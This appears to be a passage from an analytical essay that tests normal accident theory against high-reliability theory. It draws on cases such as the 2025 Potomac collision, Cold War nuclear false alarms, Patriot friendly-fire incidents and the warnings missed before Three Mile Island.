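If the group's work followed on from Perrow's, as La Porte maintained in 1994, the coupling objection does little to weaken it. The group could still have learned useful lessons about managing hazards from systems with a less dangerous structure than a reactor's. But those lessons might not apply to reactors, and most readers want to know whether they do.

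Rochlin (1989) answers the question more directly in an earlier working paper, *The Case for Experiential Knowledge*, which treats complexity and coupling as conditions that can change from hour to hour. In his medical examples, a paramedic team is tightly coupled to events because it has to respond immediately, but it is small and its work is not complex in his sense. A big-city emergency room is often both complex and tightly coupled. A heart transplant requires many specialists to coordinate, but they can schedule it and may have time to pause during the operation. It can still become tightly coupled within seconds if the patient starts to bleed heavily. Rochlin argues that some medical services are reliable because their staff constantly watch for such shifts and prepare for them.

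The same reasoning applies to a carrier. An aircraft with plenty of fuel can circle and try again, but one that is nearly out of fuel, with no airfield in reach, can't. A peacetime carrier might therefore be loosely coupled on average but very tightly coupled for minutes at a time, when its crew's skill would matter most. This is a good argument against assigning a whole industry to one cell of a chart, but it doesn't show how often the crews that the group watched were in that position.

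Rochlin could also say that slack takes work to maintain. The organizations his group studied put considerable effort into keeping spare resources and room to absorb disturbances. Sectors and separation rules protect aircraft only while controllers apply them and managers resist squeezing in more flights. On this view, loose coupling is partly the organization's achievement. But this concedes a good deal to Leveson, because the organization achieves it largely by preserving a structure.

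Rochlin was not optimistic that it would last. In every case, he wrote, experienced workers had enough time to learn their jobs, spare resources to put their ideas into practice, and the confidence to challenge managers. He thought these conditions were unstable and hard to reproduce elsewhere. Operators feared that new technology would remove their slack and their chance to learn from small errors, making errors rarer but more serious. The later history of these organizations is a rough test of this warning.

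### Choosing cases by their success

How the group chose its cases affects what later accidents can show. It studied organizations it already considered reliable. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the group never intended to test a large sample. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still uses cases chosen this way.

Her own early test of high reliability was also lenient. Dulac and colleagues report that an organization qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. An airline with 100,000 flights a year and ten crashes would pass easily, having avoided 99,990 disasters. They would instead compare accident rates for similar activities over the same operating time, and they say carrier landings have a relatively high rate by that standard.

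Choosing organizations after a good run also makes later disappointment likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers choose three organizations because they have just had five good years, and that each has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident in any five-year period. Even if nothing about them changes, the chance that at least one will have a serious accident in the next 40 years is about 92 percent. A later accident may therefore mean that the organization has become less safe, or only that it was never as safe as it looked.

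Comparing successes with failures would be a better method. Vaughan's *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024) compares air traffic control with NASA's shuttle programme. Both were government monopolies that worked to tight schedules and were chronically short of money, but only NASA had repeated catastrophes. Vaughan notes that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle while aircraft are standardized, which fits Dulac and colleagues' view that technical uncertainty matters. But the two organizations differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the contrast is due to technology. The technology varied less in Bourrier's own fieldwork at four nuclear plants. Staff at some plants often adjusted the rules informally while staff at others seldom did, a difference she attributes to how each plant was organized.

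### Why naval aviation became safer

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The drop can't simply be credited to the habits the Berkeley group admired, because these are raw counts for all of naval aviation, not only carriers, and the Navy had far fewer aircraft in 2015. If it flew a quarter as much that year (an invented figure), losses per hour would have fallen about 28-fold instead of 111-fold. That would still be a large improvement, and most of it happened before the researchers first went to sea in the 1980s.

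Some of the causes were structural. On the straight decks of early carriers, only a barrier stood between an aircraft that missed every cable and the aircraft parked ahead of it. The angled deck, which the Navy adopted in the 1950s, points the landing strip away from the parked aircraft, so a pilot who misses can take off and try again. This decoupled a missed landing from a collision with the parked aircraft. A mirror landing system showed pilots directly whether they were too high or too low, which removed some of the guesswork that Perrow associates with complexity. He also considers the jet engine simpler in its interactions than the piston engine it replaced.

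The Navy also introduced a standard maintenance programme in 1959 and standard flight procedures from 1961, and set up special squadrons to train crews on each type of aircraft. These measures probably changed attitudes as well, since a pilot who learns from a common manual can cite it when a superior wants to improvise. Dulac and colleagues add that the major improvements in carrier design came slowly, which would have given crews time to adapt.

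The timing makes culture unlikely to explain the whole decline, but the totals don't show how much each change contributed. Finding out would require comparing accident rates on ships that received the angled deck early and late, and again before and after the new procedures. When the Berkeley group observed the crews' practices, engineers had already made mistakes on the deck much less dangerous.

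### A collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard both. The helicopter was on a published route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Helicopters there had to stay below 200 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that a helicopter at that limit could pass only about 75 feet below a jet descending normally. This helicopter was above the limit. Its crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it. This arrangement, known as visual separation, makes the pilot responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, instead of the controller.

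The NTSB also looked for earlier close encounters at the airport. It counted 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024, or about one for every 62 commercial flights. In each, a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the two were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

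Leveson and colleagues attributed the safety of air traffic control to wide separation between aircraft, but the collision happened where separation was very narrow. At that height there was almost no time to correct a mistake. The system was loosely coupled nearly everywhere but tightly coupled beside one of its runways. This supports Rochlin's view that coupling varies within a system and Leveson's advice to examine particular designs.

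The thin separation on this route was not new, so a recent change of structure can't explain the accident. Resources were stretched that night, with one controller handling both helicopters and airliners. But Vaughan, writing before the collision, found that controllers had kept the system safe through decades of inadequate funding, so a shortage of staff alone doesn't explain the accident. The Federal Aviation Administration had also failed to act on its own data. In January 2026 the NTSB named the agency's placement of the route as a probable cause, along with its failure to review such routes and respond to warnings. A more attentive agency would probably have moved the helicopters. But the remedy was still structural, since the agency closed that stretch of the route to most helicopter traffic.

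The collision was the first American airline disaster on that scale since 2009. It shows that a national average can hide a badly designed part of the system, though one collision in so many millions of flights does not mean that air traffic control was never reliable.

### A carrier at war

The carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* spent much of its deployment of 2024 and 2025 fighting the Houthi movement in and around the Red Sea. This came close to the wartime test that Dulac and colleagues had lacked. The Navy investigated four serious accidents:

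- In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, one of the carrier's escorts, shot down a fighter from the *Truman* by mistake. Investigators blamed too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a crew that did not challenge mistaken decisions forcefully enough.
- In February 2025 the carrier collided with a merchant ship near Port Said. Investigators faulted the way the bridge team had handled the ship.
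- In April a fighter slid out of the hangar and into the sea while the ship was turning hard to avoid an attack. The aircraft's brakes had failed, and the bridge and the hangar crew had not communicated well enough.
- In May the arresting gear failed during a landing and another fighter went over the side. Investigators found poor maintenance, made worse by a shortage of people, limited knowledge and the pace of operations.

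Two of the lost aircraft were in flight, and their crews ejected and survived. But the list seems to describe the same practices that the Berkeley group had admired, now missing or weakened. Crew members did not check one another, teams had not trained together enough, and information did not reach the people who needed it.

The ship's basic design had not changed, but its crew had less slack, because a carrier under attack can't postpone a turn until the hangar is ready. Resources were also short, at least for the arresting gear. The weak culture was therefore probably both a cause of the accidents and partly a result of the strain. The collision near Port Said is harder to blame on combat, since nobody was attacking the ship at the time.

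Two of the four accidents also lay outside what the Berkeley group had mainly studied. Roberts notes that flight operations may not represent the whole of a carrier's work, which also includes navigation and weapons handling. The failed landing is the most relevant to the original findings, but one such loss in a long deployment is compatible with the older figures, which came from too few landings to rule out an occasional accident.

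### Electricity after the fieldwork

California restructured its electricity industry after the group had studied it. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had generated power, transmitted it and delivered it to customers. From 1998 a separate body, the California Independent System Operator, ran the transmission grid and relied on markets to supply much of the power. Its controllers had to balance the grid without commanding the generators.

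Emery Roe and Paul Schulman watched these controllers at work and, in *High Reliability Management* (2008), classified the situations they faced by how unpredictable conditions were and how many options remained for responding. When conditions were calm and there was plenty of spare capacity, controllers could rely on reserves. In volatile conditions, they assembled a solution just in time if they had many options, but if they had few, they could only make quick fixes that might cause new problems later. During the crisis of 2000 and 2001, controllers sometimes had to cut power to groups of customers in turn, but they prevented an uncontrolled collapse of the grid.

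The grid is better evidence for the high-reliability position than the peacetime carriers are, because it was tightly coupled and skilled controllers compensated for a reorganization that had made it harder to manage. But Roe and Schulman warned that controllers could not work at the limit of their abilities indefinitely, so the controllers' success was no reason to leave the structure as it was.

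PG&E's later record was much worse. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people. In 2016 a jury convicted the company of violating pipeline safety law and obstructing the NTSB's investigation. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which started when a worn hook on an old transmission tower broke and dropped a live power line.

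No theory of complexity is needed to explain either disaster, since a bad weld and a worn hook are single-component failures that inspection and replacement could have prevented. The disasters also don't refute the original research, which covered electric operations and a nuclear plant, not gas pipelines or the upkeep of remote towers. But they are a reason not to describe a whole company as highly reliable just because some of its control rooms are. The people in those control rooms had little say over how much the company spent on old pipes and hooks.

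The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 looks much more like one of Perrow's system accidents. Voltage on the grid rose too high, and generators disconnected automatically to protect themselves. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss tended to push it higher and disconnect more generators. The collapse took seconds, too little time for anyone in a control room to work out what was happening. The Berkeley group never studied the Iberian grid, so the blackout is evidence about the technology, not about the group's judgment of its cases.

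Spain's government reported in June 2025 that the grid operator had scheduled too few plants able to control voltage, that some of those plants had done less than the rules required, and that others had disconnected too early. The operator rejected the criticism of its planning. The generation mix had also changed faster than the rules, which did not yet let most wind and solar plants actively adjust to voltage changes. More vigilant controllers might have scheduled another plant the day before, but their attitudes could make no difference once the cascade had started.

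Power returned to nearly all customers by the next morning. Roberts describes Schulman and Roe's distinction between events that must never happen, such as a release of radiation, and events that are bound to happen sometimes, such as power cuts, where the test is how quickly people recover. The Iberian grid failed completely by the first standard but did fairly well by the second, largely because operators could divide the network into sections, restart them separately and reconnect them.

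## Which theory does the accident record support?

Researchers can easily fit a single blackout or collision to a favourite theory afterwards. A fairer test is to work out beforehand what each theory predicts, then check the predictions against a set of cases. Few have tried this, and Scott Sagan was the first to do it at length, using the history of American nuclear weapons.

### Sagan's hard case

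For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to look for accidents and near misses. He concentrated on points where the two theories predict different behaviour. The lecture slides *Sagan (The origins of accidents)* set out the contrast roughly as follows:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other goals |
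| Backups | They make the system safer | They add complexity and new risks |
| Preparation | Culture, practice and simulation keep people ready | Nobody can train for dangers they haven't imagined |
| Errors | Organizations learn from them | Denial and under-reporting spoil the lessons |

Scott Sagan chose to study nuclear weapons because they seemed unlikely to fit Perrow's theory. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, the country's leaders badly wanted to prevent one, and the armed forces could isolate, drill and discipline their people far more than a company could. If the problems Perrow expected occurred even there, they would probably occur in less careful organizations too.

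### Two false warnings in one day

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported an incoming missile that they expected to land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. NORAD, the command that defended North America against air and missile attack, went on alert. The predicted time passed without an explosion, and Moorestown explained the mistake. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they became confused. The disarmament group Nuclear Age Peace Foundation includes this account in a list of mishaps, which follows Sagan's book where accounts differ.

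Two safeguards should have caught the error sooner. Other radars were supposed to cover the same area, but they weren't operating. A separate facility normally told the station when satellites would pass, but it was doing other work because of the crisis.

That afternoon, operators at a newly opened radar station in Laredo mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown and so considered it more reliable, which is odd given that morning's events. Moorestown did not correct the misunderstanding. By the time NORAD's commander heard about the warning, nobody had reported an impact, and NORAD gave the warning little credence.

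The Moorestown warning looks much like the start of a system accident. The tape and the satellite were harmless separately, and preparations for war had weakened the checks that would have distinguished them. But there was some slack, since NORAD could wait a few minutes to find out whether anything had hit Florida. Waiting would have been much harder if the screens had shown hundreds of missiles heading for American bases.

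Another incident that week fits Perrow's theory less well. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a world war had begun, but someone drove a car towards the runway and signalled them to stop. The faulty wiring was an ordinary component failure that a test of the alarm could have revealed.

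### The bomber at Thule

The United States watched for Soviet missiles from a radar station at Thule in Greenland. An attack might begin by destroying the station, so NORAD needed to know at all times whether it was still there. NORAD had direct radio contact with the station and a "bomb alarm" that would turn red at headquarters if a sensor detected a nuclear flash. It could also relay messages through a nuclear-armed B-52 that circled nearby. According to the National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"*, the bomber's monitoring of the station was secret.

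On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on the bomber. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at Thule, but the crew had to bail out before they could tell headquarters about the emergency. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. The conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion, although the weapons' design at the time could not guarantee this outcome.

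A nuclear explosion would have turned the bomb alarm red and cut both radio links, just as a Soviet attack would have. Officials would have had little reason to suspect an accident, because the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule. Someone had apparently changed the route without informing the White House.

This is an example of common-mode failure, because a single crash could have corrupted all three channels, one of which was the aircraft carrying the bombs. Yet the same kind of backup had been useful in November 1961, when the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, lost contact with NORAD and the early-warning stations. The supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews started their engines. Headquarters then radioed a B-52 near Thule, whose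 crew contacted the early-warning station there and reported that there had been no attack.

So an airborne bomber resolved one false alarm and could have falsely confirmed a much worse one. The two incidents show that engineers and commanders had overestimated how independent their channels were, though two cases are too few to show whether the backup was worth having on balance. The remedy was structural, in that the day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

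### The detonation that never happened

Perrow, who is not a neutral judge, says that Sagan checked his cases against both theories and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also found that rivalry between groups inside the nuclear forces had made training ineffective and kept people from learning from accidents. Members of the Berkeley group disputed whether Sagan had stated their theory correctly.

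A defender of the nuclear forces has a simpler reply: no weapon detonated by accident and no false warning started a war, so there were enough safeguards, even though they were imperfect. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, took roughly this position after a training tape caused another false warning in 1979. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that Brown told President Carter false warnings were virtually inevitable but "human safeguards" would keep them under control.

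People can read a near miss as evidence that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. When a B-52 broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its hydrogen bombs went through every arming step except one, according to an interview published by the History News Network. An optimist will say that the last switch worked, and a pessimist will say that only one switch was left. Sagan recognized this difficulty, and the slides call it a catch-22 because the more near misses a historian finds, the more often the system seems to have coped.

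We also can't tell from the clean record whether the system is very safe or has been rather lucky. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all of them would be 82 percent. If the risk were 14 percent per incident, the chance would still be about 5 percent.

Sagan's evidence is stronger on the smaller questions in the table. Safety competed with readiness, and backups that looked independent sometimes weren't. This weakens the optimistic theory as he stated it, but doesn't establish that an accidental nuclear war was bound to happen.

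### Counting leaks at refineries

Oil refineries allow a more ordinary test because they resemble one another but differ in complexity, and their small accidents are common enough to count. Frederick Wolf tried this in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), noting that there had been very few tests of the theory since 1984.

Wolf first had to quantify complexity. According to *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005), Wolf described each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes linking them, and the nodes where they connect and where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he estimated the largest number of different states the plant could be in.

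That number grows very quickly. If each node could only be low, normal or high, ten nodes would have 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, possible combinations, and 20 nodes would have about 3.5 billion. The index therefore captures the growth in combinations that Perrow cared about.

Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. This supports the theory, since the result could have turned out otherwise. But a plant with twice as many pipes and valves also has about twice as many places to leak, even if no two failures ever interact, so a comparison has to adjust for the number of parts before attributing the extra accidents to interaction. The accident counts also include accidents the theory doesn't try to explain, because a release from one corroded pipe counts the same as one from an unexpected combination of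 faults.

*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. The number of releases was related to the resources a refinery had available, and a relationship that strong would appear by chance about once in 100 times if none existed. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the refining process. If so, the same equipment can be more or less tightly coupled depending on how much its owner spends.

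*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a related paper on the 70 refineries, found that capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with releases or with the rate of recorded injuries. General slack may protect a plant better than money designated for safety. But refineries with bad records may have spent more on safety because they had to, which would hide any benefit.

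Sammarco tested an earlier link in Perrow's argument, the claim that complexity makes systems harder to understand. He asked 32 people to operate a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting control system, with half starting on each. They found the more complex version harder to predict, observe and use. A lighting system is far less hazardous than a reactor, but the experiment has one advantage over the accident studies because the same people tried both designs.

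### Faults that the designers already knew about

Military software seems likely to have normal accidents. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that both theories miss an important cause because they concentrate on what happens once a system is in use. Officials and contractors make many of the important decisions years earlier, when they write the requirements and design the software. The American military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which the stages follow a fixed order. Users can comment only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

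Ding worked out what this explanation and the two older theories each predicted for four cases, then checked these predictions against official documents and interviews. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers had blamed on complexity or poor training.

One case is the Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, which had three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later it locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile without hurting anyone. About a week after that it shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These three incidents were a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

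The Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory fairly well because when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track" that looked like a ballistic missile. But ghost tracks played no part in the other two incidents. The Patriot's difficulty in telling friends from enemies had already shown up in exercises. Testers had also found that it could mistake aircraft for missiles, yet nobody fixed the problem or covered it in the operators' training.

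High-reliability theory does only a little better. The crews were inexperienced and trusted the computer too much, but even experts would have had little time or information to overrule it. Army researchers began with a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to study whether operators were alert enough. After reviewing 20 years of the system's development, they warned against blaming the operators too much and pointed to faulty design concepts.

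An earlier Patriot failure is a simpler example. In 1991 an Iraqi missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot failed to intercept it because a timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better habits among the soldiers would not have fixed the fault.

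Ding found a similar pattern on the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Their display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so they had to work it out from successive readings during combat. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding that information. The official report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but does not mention RCA.

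Ding's fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, an Air Force software team that worked closely with users repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. The case is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because it covers a single mission and a less dangerous kind of failure.

The larger problem with the three accidents is that if nearly all military software of the period was developed with the waterfall method, nearly all accidents involving such software would follow its use, whether or not the method was to blame. Ding would need to compare accident rates for similar systems developed in different ways. His argument is stronger when he shows that people knew about particular faults and had no easy way to get them fixed.

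The charge that accident theorists ignored procurement is also a little unfair. In his 1982 study for the Navy, Perrow asked why designers neglect the people who use their equipment, and gave much the same answer. Ding's cases are evidence against complexity and coupling as a full explanation of these accidents, but they are consistent with Perrow's argument about power.

### How many accidents are normal?

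Hopkins argued in 1999 that normal accident theory covers only a very small category of accidents and is of little use for policy. He also thought its concepts were too loosely defined to settle which accidents it covers. Separately, he objected that bringing in power as an explanation replaces the theory.

Whether the Patriot accident looks normal depends on how the system is defined. A ghost track is outside interference if the system is a single battery, but an unexpected interaction between parts if the system is all the batteries in the area. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, make this point in general terms. They add that no record of safe operation, however long, can rule out a future normal accident, and conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. They still want engineers to learn it, because societies keep building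 the kind of systems it describes as if it were untrue.

Their criticism applies to the claim that an accident must happen eventually, but much less to the claim that complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents than simpler ones, which Wolf was able to test. The second claim is more modest but more useful to someone choosing between two designs.

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain the accident, which is the theory's best example. The neglected warnings after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse fit this account well. He adds that blaming management protects the operators from unfair blame just as well as Perrow's theory does.

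Perrow's point that nobody investigates an uneventful shift suggests a partial answer, because nobody investigates uneventful plants either. If most nuclear companies had mislaid a few warnings, mislaid warnings alone can't explain why this reactor melted. The two explanations are compatible in any case. Poor communication explains why the operators were unprepared, and the interaction of several failures explains why they found the accident so hard to understand.

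Perrow has done as much as anyone to shrink the category of normal accidents. In his encyclopedia entry, written around 2001, he says that the *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez* disasters were not really system accidents and were "clearly avoidable". His 2012 list of management failures added Fukushima and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He also recalled predicting in 1984 that a major nuclear disaster would happen within a decade, and Chernobyl happened two years later. But if Chernobyl was not a normal accident, his structural theory doesn't explain why the prediction came true.

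Accidents that are inevitable under the theory are therefore a small part of the record. If Perrow's early estimate for nuclear plants is right, an organization that prevented all the others would cut its total by at least 90 percent. This is a strong argument for trying harder to prevent accidents, though the inevitable share might be quite different among the worst disasters, which matter most.

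Structure can still determine how bad a preventable accident becomes. The US government calculated that 17 releases from American chemical plants in 20 years had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None killed on that scale, because the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing. Perrow lists these as a large quantity of poison, the wrong wind, and people living nearby in flimsy houses without warning. Moving a plant away from houses or storing less poison would help even if bad management caused the leak.

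Calling a disaster preventable also leaves open whether culture or power was to blame. The company that ran Fukushima admitted to evading regulations, training its workers poorly and neglecting emergency preparations, and either culture or power could explain those failures. Ding's account of why the military kept the waterfall method allows for both explanations. The big contractors had lucrative programmes to protect, and the senior officials who might have overruled them had grown up with the method.

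## Can an organization learn when the worst failure must never happen?

Testers found some of the Patriot's faults in exercises, and nobody fixed them. An organization can at least hope to do better with small mistakes, which it can study and correct without much harm. The worst mistakes are harder to learn from, because nobody can let a reactor melt down or a warhead explode to find out what was wrong with it.

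### Trials without errors

La Porte and Consolini wrote in their 1991 article that high-reliability organizations need "trials without errors", since the next error might be the last trial. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already attacked almost the same phrase in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that people learn only by making mistakes. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve as users find the faults, so a society that allows fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have survived a demand for proof that it was harmless.

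Wildavsky also thought that too much precaution could make disasters worse. People can imagine endless dangers, and only large organizations can afford to guard against them all. Such organizations tend to respond in the same way everywhere, so an unexpected event does more damage. He preferred to guard against the most likely or most dangerous events and keep resources in reserve for the rest, a strategy he called resilience. Resilience depends on variety, so he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever threatened to dominate the energy supply. In his later book *Searching for Safety* (1988), he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

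The value of a lesson depends on how many trials are left. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, and studying one failure halves the risk from then on, the lesson prevents an average of one failure over the next 2/*p* trials, which offsets the failure that was studied. With a hypothetical risk of 1 in a million per flight and ten million flights a year, this takes about ten weeks. For the 400 imaginary nuclear plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster a year, it would take five years.

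The size of the loss doesn't affect this calculation, because the failure prevented is as bad as the one people learned from. But the calculation holds only if the trials continue. If a failure ends the industry, or kills the people who would have used what it taught, nobody benefits from the lesson. Bourrier reports that the Berkeley group was reluctant to follow Wildavsky for roughly this reason, since it was studying organizations in which one error could end the whole industry.

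### How little a clean record proves

An organization that has never had a disaster can try to learn from its successes instead, but this is very slow. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

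(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This rule is behind the earlier estimate that 375 million aircraft handlings without a collision put the collision rate below about 1 in 125 million.

A single system that has run for ten years without a disaster has an *n* of only 10. The approximation is rough for so small an *n*, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 percent a year. A system that averaged a disaster about every four years would still have a 1 in 20 chance of going ten years without one. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without a disaster, or 30 years of watching 100 identical systems. The systems also have to stay the same throughout, since a major change to the equipment or the way people use it makes the earlier years less relevant.

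### Substitutes for disaster

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe two ways organizations learn from events that hardly ever happen. They can examine the few events they have in more detail, or they can simulate the experience they lack. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends the first method to airlines, which have so few accidents that they are running out of cases to study. It advises them to treat an unusual event as a detailed story instead of a single data point.

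Although Three Mile Island adds only one accident to the statistics, a detailed account of it includes the misleading valve light, the hidden indicator and the late printout. Engineers at other plants could immediately look for each of these problems. But people can also draw the wrong lesson from such an account, and March and colleagues warn that none of these methods guarantees valid knowledge or even agreement about what happened.

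The drawback of simulation is that somebody must decide in advance which features of the real world matter. When regulators test whether a jet engine can survive hitting birds, they run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. The birds have to be freshly killed, because thawed ones have lost moisture. According to Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast. Flight simulators and emergency drills have the same weakness, since people can use them to rehearse only the failures their designers thought of.

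Near misses are real events and much more common than accidents, but people must interpret them. Sagan found that rivalry and denial interfered with that interpretation. An organization must then act on the warnings, which the Federal Aviation Administration failed to do before the Potomac collision of 2025.

Researchers disagree about how well organizations learn from failure. Qualitative studies tend to find that learning is the exception, while statistical studies find large effects. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* offers one reason for the difference. It applied a standard statistical method to simulated data that contained no learning, and the method still produced strong evidence of learning. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) reviewed more than a decade of accident analysis methods and concluded that these had produced only part of the learning they promised. Their example of a repeated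 lesson was the loss of *Columbia*, which had similar causes to the loss of *Challenger*.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

An incident similar to the Three Mile Island accident had already happened at Davis-Besse in September 1977. As at Three Mile Island, the operators cut the water injection because they saw the pressurizer filling. They then found the stuck valve, and the core was undamaged. The two plants' reactors came from the same manufacturer, so other plants could have learned from the incident with almost no harm done.

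Perrow's 1981 article describes what happened next. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelley to investigate. Kelley then gave a seminar on the operators' mistake and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment. Kelley's superior, Dunn, had the warning circulated. One engineer replied, but had misunderstood it.

The memo, now with a colleague called Novack, then went to the customer service department, which reviewed anything that might interrupt a plant's operation. Its manager, Karrasch, said he had given the memo to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Novack kept calling for months. Finally an engineer called Walters met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked about the memo. Karrasch answered with something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. Walters could not tell whether he meant that the pressurizer wouldn't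 overfill or that the core would stay covered, and did not pursue it. Babcock & Wilcox sent the warning to the plants after the accident.

A second warning came from outside the company. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was considering a similar reactor, worked out on paper how a leak could mislead operators into cutting the injection. The NRC received his analysis in November 1977, replied that it understood the problem, and told nobody else. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters. Devanney writes in *TMI Lessons* that the utility later brought a $4 billion claim against the NRC for not passing on the news from Davis-Besse.

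The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed a serious lack of communication within and among the companies, and found a similar problem at the NRC. Perrow thought this explained nothing. He sided with Karrasch, who insisted that he had given the memo a low priority because new NRC standards had created more urgent work. The memo's importance became clear only in hindsight. Plants were also sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, by this article's count, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. A letter from the NRC (1980) mentions that its safeguards committee reviewed the reports from 1976 to 1978, but the review is dated September 1979, six months after the accident.

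But one person could read a year's 2,000 reports in a working year, at an hour each. Judging which ones matter is harder. Suppose, to invent some figures, that four of the 2,000 foreshadow a disaster, and that a good reader flags three of those along with 5 percent of the others. That makes about 100 false alarms and three real warnings. An industry with some 70 plants could surely investigate a hundred or so cases a year. Perrow argues persuasively that operators could not have absorbed every warning in circulation, and that linking all the plants together would have overwhelmed them with signals. His argument is weaker against having a small central staff read the reports and pass on a few.

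A better culture might have helped more at this point than anywhere else in the accident, because answering a memo requires no new hardware. Yet Kelley, Dunn, Novack and Michelson already had the questioning attitude that INSAG would later recommend, and they still couldn't make anyone reply. A structural remedy would have been a rule that such warnings go out to the plants by a fixed date unless somebody objects in writing, so that customer service couldn't stop a memo by ignoring it.

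The memo might not have saved the core. The company's training department believed operators already knew not to cut the injection during a leak, but the operators at Davis-Besse had cut it anyway. The crew at Three Mile Island also didn't realize they had a leak.

### How airliners became reliable

Airliners are as complex as many hazardous technologies, yet they almost never crash because a part or a design has failed. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that aviation's safety methods transfer to other industries much less well than people suppose.

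His earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox*, explains the reasoning. American regulators require each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for an average of a billion flight-hours before failing. A single test would take more than 114,000 years to cover a billion hours, and by the 3/*n* rule it would need three times as long. Engineers therefore test the parts separately and multiply their failure rates, but common-mode failures can make that calculation wrong, and the tests may leave out something important about real flights. Downer concludes that such calculations can't justify this much confidence, yet the later record of most airliners has borne them out.

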